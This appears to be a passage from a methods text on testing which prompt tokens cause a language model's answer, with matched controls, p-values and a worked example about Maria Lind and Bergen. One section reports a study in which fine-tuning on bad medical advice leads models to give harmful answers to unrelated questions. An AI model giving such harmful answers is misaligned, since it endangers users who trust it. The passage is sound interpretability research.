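Planted causes also help interpret a test that finds nothing on a real prompt. We can insert a sentence with a known effect into the prompt and repeat the test. If the test misses that sentence too, it may have found nothing the first time only because it was too weak.

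### Matched controls

A large effect from removing a subset means little until we know what removing other tokens would do. An experiment in *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) shows both why a control is useful and how hard it is to match one properly. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Masud and Parvez scored every token in the training answers by how much such fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. They then trained new models on the same text but left the top-scoring 40% of tokens out of the training objective, so the models still read those tokens but were not trained to predict them. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers.

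| Training objective | Llama model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| all tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| without a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| without the top-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

This experiment tests which training tokens a model learned a behavior from, not which tokens in a prompt led to an output, but the logic of the control is the same. The random mask in the middle row rules out the possibility that training on 60% of the tokens is simply too little to produce the behavior.

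The comparison with a random mask doesn't rule out the possibility that the top-scoring mask worked because it removed surprising tokens. High-scoring tokens tended to be surprising, meaning the original model had given them a low probability (the correlation was 0.68). Surprising tokens contribute most to the training objective, so the top-scoring mask removed more of the training signal than the random mask did, although both covered the same number of tokens. Dropping any equally surprising 40% of tokens might also have worked. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and leave a control matched for surprise to future work. They also trained only one model per condition, so we can't tell how much the rates would vary between training runs.

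Edits to prompts need controls too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so the first result alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

Their remedy is to compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of medical decisions this way, only 5 of 120 tests found a significantly larger effect from the targeted edits. The comparison still detected a real effect in a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies: a small gender bias in a consistent direction. Measures based on the full probabilities were much more sensitive than counting changed answers, since an answer's probability can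 fall from 95% to 85% without changing the answer.

### A procedure

The steps below combine these lessons with the tests from earlier sections.

1. State the contrast: which outcome to measure, which tokens stay fixed, and what replaces a removed token.
2. Replace all the tokens under study to find the model's default answer.
3. Keep only the subset.
4. Remove only the subset.
5. Run the same two tests on matched controls.
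6. Repeat with several replacements.
7. Search the rest of the prompt for tokens that can stand in for the subset.
8. Change what the subset says and see whether the answer changes as predicted.
9. Report effect sizes with their uncertainty.

Many evaluations use only steps 3 and 4. For instance, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) has a "recovery" test that keeps only the top tokens and a "disruption" test that removes them. Both replace the removed tokens with zero embeddings. Such tests can fairly compare scoring methods under one kind of edit, but they leave out most of what we need to judge a single subset.

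### The procedure on a 200-token prompt

Suppose we extend the prompt about Maria Lind to a 189-word passage, followed by the same 11 words as before: "In which city does the architect live? Answer in one word." The model answers "Bergen", and a search for a sufficient subset returns eight words, "Maria Lind, an architect, now lives in Bergen". A real search would usually return scattered words, but a full clause makes the edits easier to follow. The passage also contains two clauses we will use later, "She works at a small firm in Oslo" and "Each Monday she takes the train from Bergen". All numbers are again illustrative.

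For the contrast, the outcome is the lead of "Bergen" over "Oslo", log p(Bergen) − log p(Oslo). The question and the instruction stay fixed. We replace any words we remove with the same number of words of ordinary text about the museum's roof and opening hours, which mentions no city. We write five such fillers and average over them. Measuring the answer itself is better than measuring how much the network's internal state moves, because Chlenski and colleagues found that the size of the internal change poorly predicted the effect on the answer.

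| What the model reads | Lead of "Bergen" |
|---|---|
| the full prompt | 5.0 |
| filler in place of the whole passage | −0.5 |
| only the subset kept | 4.6 |
| only the subset replaced | 4.1 |
| only the train clause replaced | 4.6 |
| both the subset and the train clause replaced | −0.3 |

With the whole passage replaced, the model leans slightly toward Oslo, so "Bergen" is not its default answer. The passage raises the lead by 5.5. The eight-word subset alone raises it from −0.5 to 4.6, which is 93% of that increase. These words can therefore produce most of the lead, but the model doesn't need them to answer "Bergen". When we replace only those eight words and keep everything else, the lead falls by just 0.9.

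#### Comparing with controls

The rest of the passage contains 19 clauses of about eight words, most of which mention a person or a place. These clauses match the subset in size and roughly in kind. For each one, we keep only that clause, then remove only that clause, using the same five fillers. Position is harder to match in a short passage, so we instead check that the results don't depend on whether a clause comes early or late.

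None of the 19 clauses alone gives "Bergen" as large a lead as the subset does. The train clause alone gives "Bergen" a lead of 3.4, a first sign that the passage contains the answer twice. "She works at a small firm in Oslo" alone gives "Bergen" a lead of −3.9, so the model answers "Oslo".

If we had run the same search for eight words that yield "Oslo", it would have found that clause. The passage therefore contains a sufficient subset for an answer the model didn't give. Like the scrambled labels in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, this shows what the search can produce when it has the wrong target. So being sufficient for "Bergen" isn't enough to show that a subset caused the model to give that answer.

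In the removal test, 2 of the 19 controls lower the lead by 0.9 or more. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, give a simple formula for turning such a count into a p-value. They compare the original output with the outputs under K plausible replacements, but the same count works for K controls:

p = (1 + number of controls with at least as large an effect) / (K + 1)

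Here p = 3/20 = 0.15, so removing the subset has no clearly larger effect than removing another clause. With 19 controls, p can't fall below 0.05, so stronger evidence requires more controls.

The keep-only result has a p-value of 1/20, but the search biased this result by choosing words that did well when kept alone. These words would probably beat randomly chosen controls even if the model had ignored them on the full text. Burns and colleagues point to this "winner's curse", in which we overestimate an effect because we selected it for looking large. Testing with fillers that the search didn't use removes part of the bias. The removal test is less biased because the search didn't test removals.

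#### Changing the replacement

With the five fillers, removing the subset lowers the lead by 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. We also try plain deletion and padding tokens:

| Replacement | Lead with only the subset kept | Fall in the lead when we remove only the subset |
|---|---|---|
| museum text (average) | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| deletion | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| padding | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The sizes differ, but with all three replacements, the model answers "Bergen" from the subset alone and still answers "Bergen" without the subset. If padding had reversed one of these results, we would have to limit the claim to the other two replacements.

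#### Looking for a stand-in

We now leave the subset out and remove each of the other 19 clauses in turn. Most removals barely matter, but removing the train clause lowers the lead from 4.1 to −0.3. With the subset in place, removing the train clause had lowered it by only 0.4. The excess, as defined for groups of tokens earlier, is

5.3 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 4.0

Either clause alone can keep the answer at "Bergen", and removing both returns the model almost to its default. This explains why the subset looked unimportant in the removal test. If we hadn't removed both clauses, we might have concluded that the model didn't use the subset.

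#### Changing what the subset says

Before the last test, we write down a prediction. If the model takes the city from the subset, it should answer "Trondheim" when we put "Trondheim" there, even though the train clause still points to Bergen.

| City in the subset | City in the train clause | Probability of "Bergen" | Probability of "Trondheim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | Bergen | 0.97 | 0.00 |
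| Trondheim | Bergen | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Bergen | Trondheim | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Trondheim | Trondheim | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The answer follows the subset when the two clauses disagree. As a control inspired by Yang and colleagues, we also reword the subset as "Maria Lind, who designs buildings, resides in Bergen". This changes four words instead of one, but the lead only falls from 5.0 to 4.8, so the model is responding to the city rather than to the fact that the text was edited.

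This test creates a conflict that the original prompt didn't contain. It shows that the subset is causally relevant and outweighs the train clause, but it can't show how the model combined the two when they agreed.

#### Reporting the result

A report should give each effect with its uncertainty and say which edit produced it. In the removal test, the average fall across the five fillers is 0.9, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. This interval reflects only the variation between fillers. Rerunning the unedited prompt a few times shows how much the lead varies without any edit. The whole example takes a little over 300 runs of the model, most of them for the controls and the search for a stand-in.

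The conclusion might read, "With the question fixed and museum text as filler, the eight words restore 93% of the passage's effect. Changing the city in them changes the answer, but removing them does not, because a later clause implies the same city." Somebody else could check every part of this conclusion, although it is less tidy than "these eight words caused the answer".

Sampled answers of more than a word or two need a different measure of uncertainty. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that a difference between one answer sampled before an edit and one sampled after may be due to chance. They therefore sample many answers to both the original and the edited prompt. They measure how similar in meaning the original prompt's answers are to one another and to the edited prompt's answers. The effect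 size is the gap between these two sets of similarities. To get a p-value, they shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the one observed. A high p-value means only that this measure detected no change, and the edit may still have affected something it doesn't capture.

If a claim covers many prompts, its uncertainty estimate should treat each prompt as one unit, because tokens from the same prompt are not independent evidence. Chlenski and colleagues do this by resampling whole prompts to calculate their intervals. Anyone who tests many subsets should also correct for the number of tests. At a significance threshold of 0.05, testing 20 irrelevant subsets produces one false positive on average.

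### What each pattern of results supports

In this table, "yes" means the result exceeds the matched controls and holds under the replacements tested. The first five rows assume that the model's default answer differs from the original one.

| Gives the answer alone | Answer changes when we remove it | Answer changes as predicted when we change its content | Claim the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
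| yes | yes | yes | The answer depends on the subset's content, and the subset is both sufficient and necessary under these edits. |
| yes | no | yes | The subset is causally relevant, but other tokens can stand in for it. |
| yes | no | no | The subset could produce the answer, but nothing shows that the model used it on the full prompt. |
| no | yes | yes | The answer depends on the subset together with other tokens. |
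| no | yes | no | Removing the subset disrupts the answer, but its content may not be the reason. |
| any result, but the default answer is the same | no | no | The tests give no reason to credit the subset with the answer. |

The example about Maria Lind fits the second row. In the third row, the subset is sufficient for the output but fails as a causal explanation. The earlier review of a terrible day and a movie that was "not great" would fit here if the model judged the full text by "not great" and the subset was "terrible". Someone who ran only the keep-only test would then wrongly report "terrible" as the cause.

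Even results in the third row don't rule out a causal role for the subset; they only fail to establish one. If a prompt states a fact three times, changing one copy may not change the answer because the other two still state the original fact. To check for this, we can first change all the copies together, then remove the other two and change only the subset's copy. The first test shows whether the answer depends on the fact at all, and the second shows whether the subset can supply it. For exact copies, edits to the prompt may not be able to reveal more than that.
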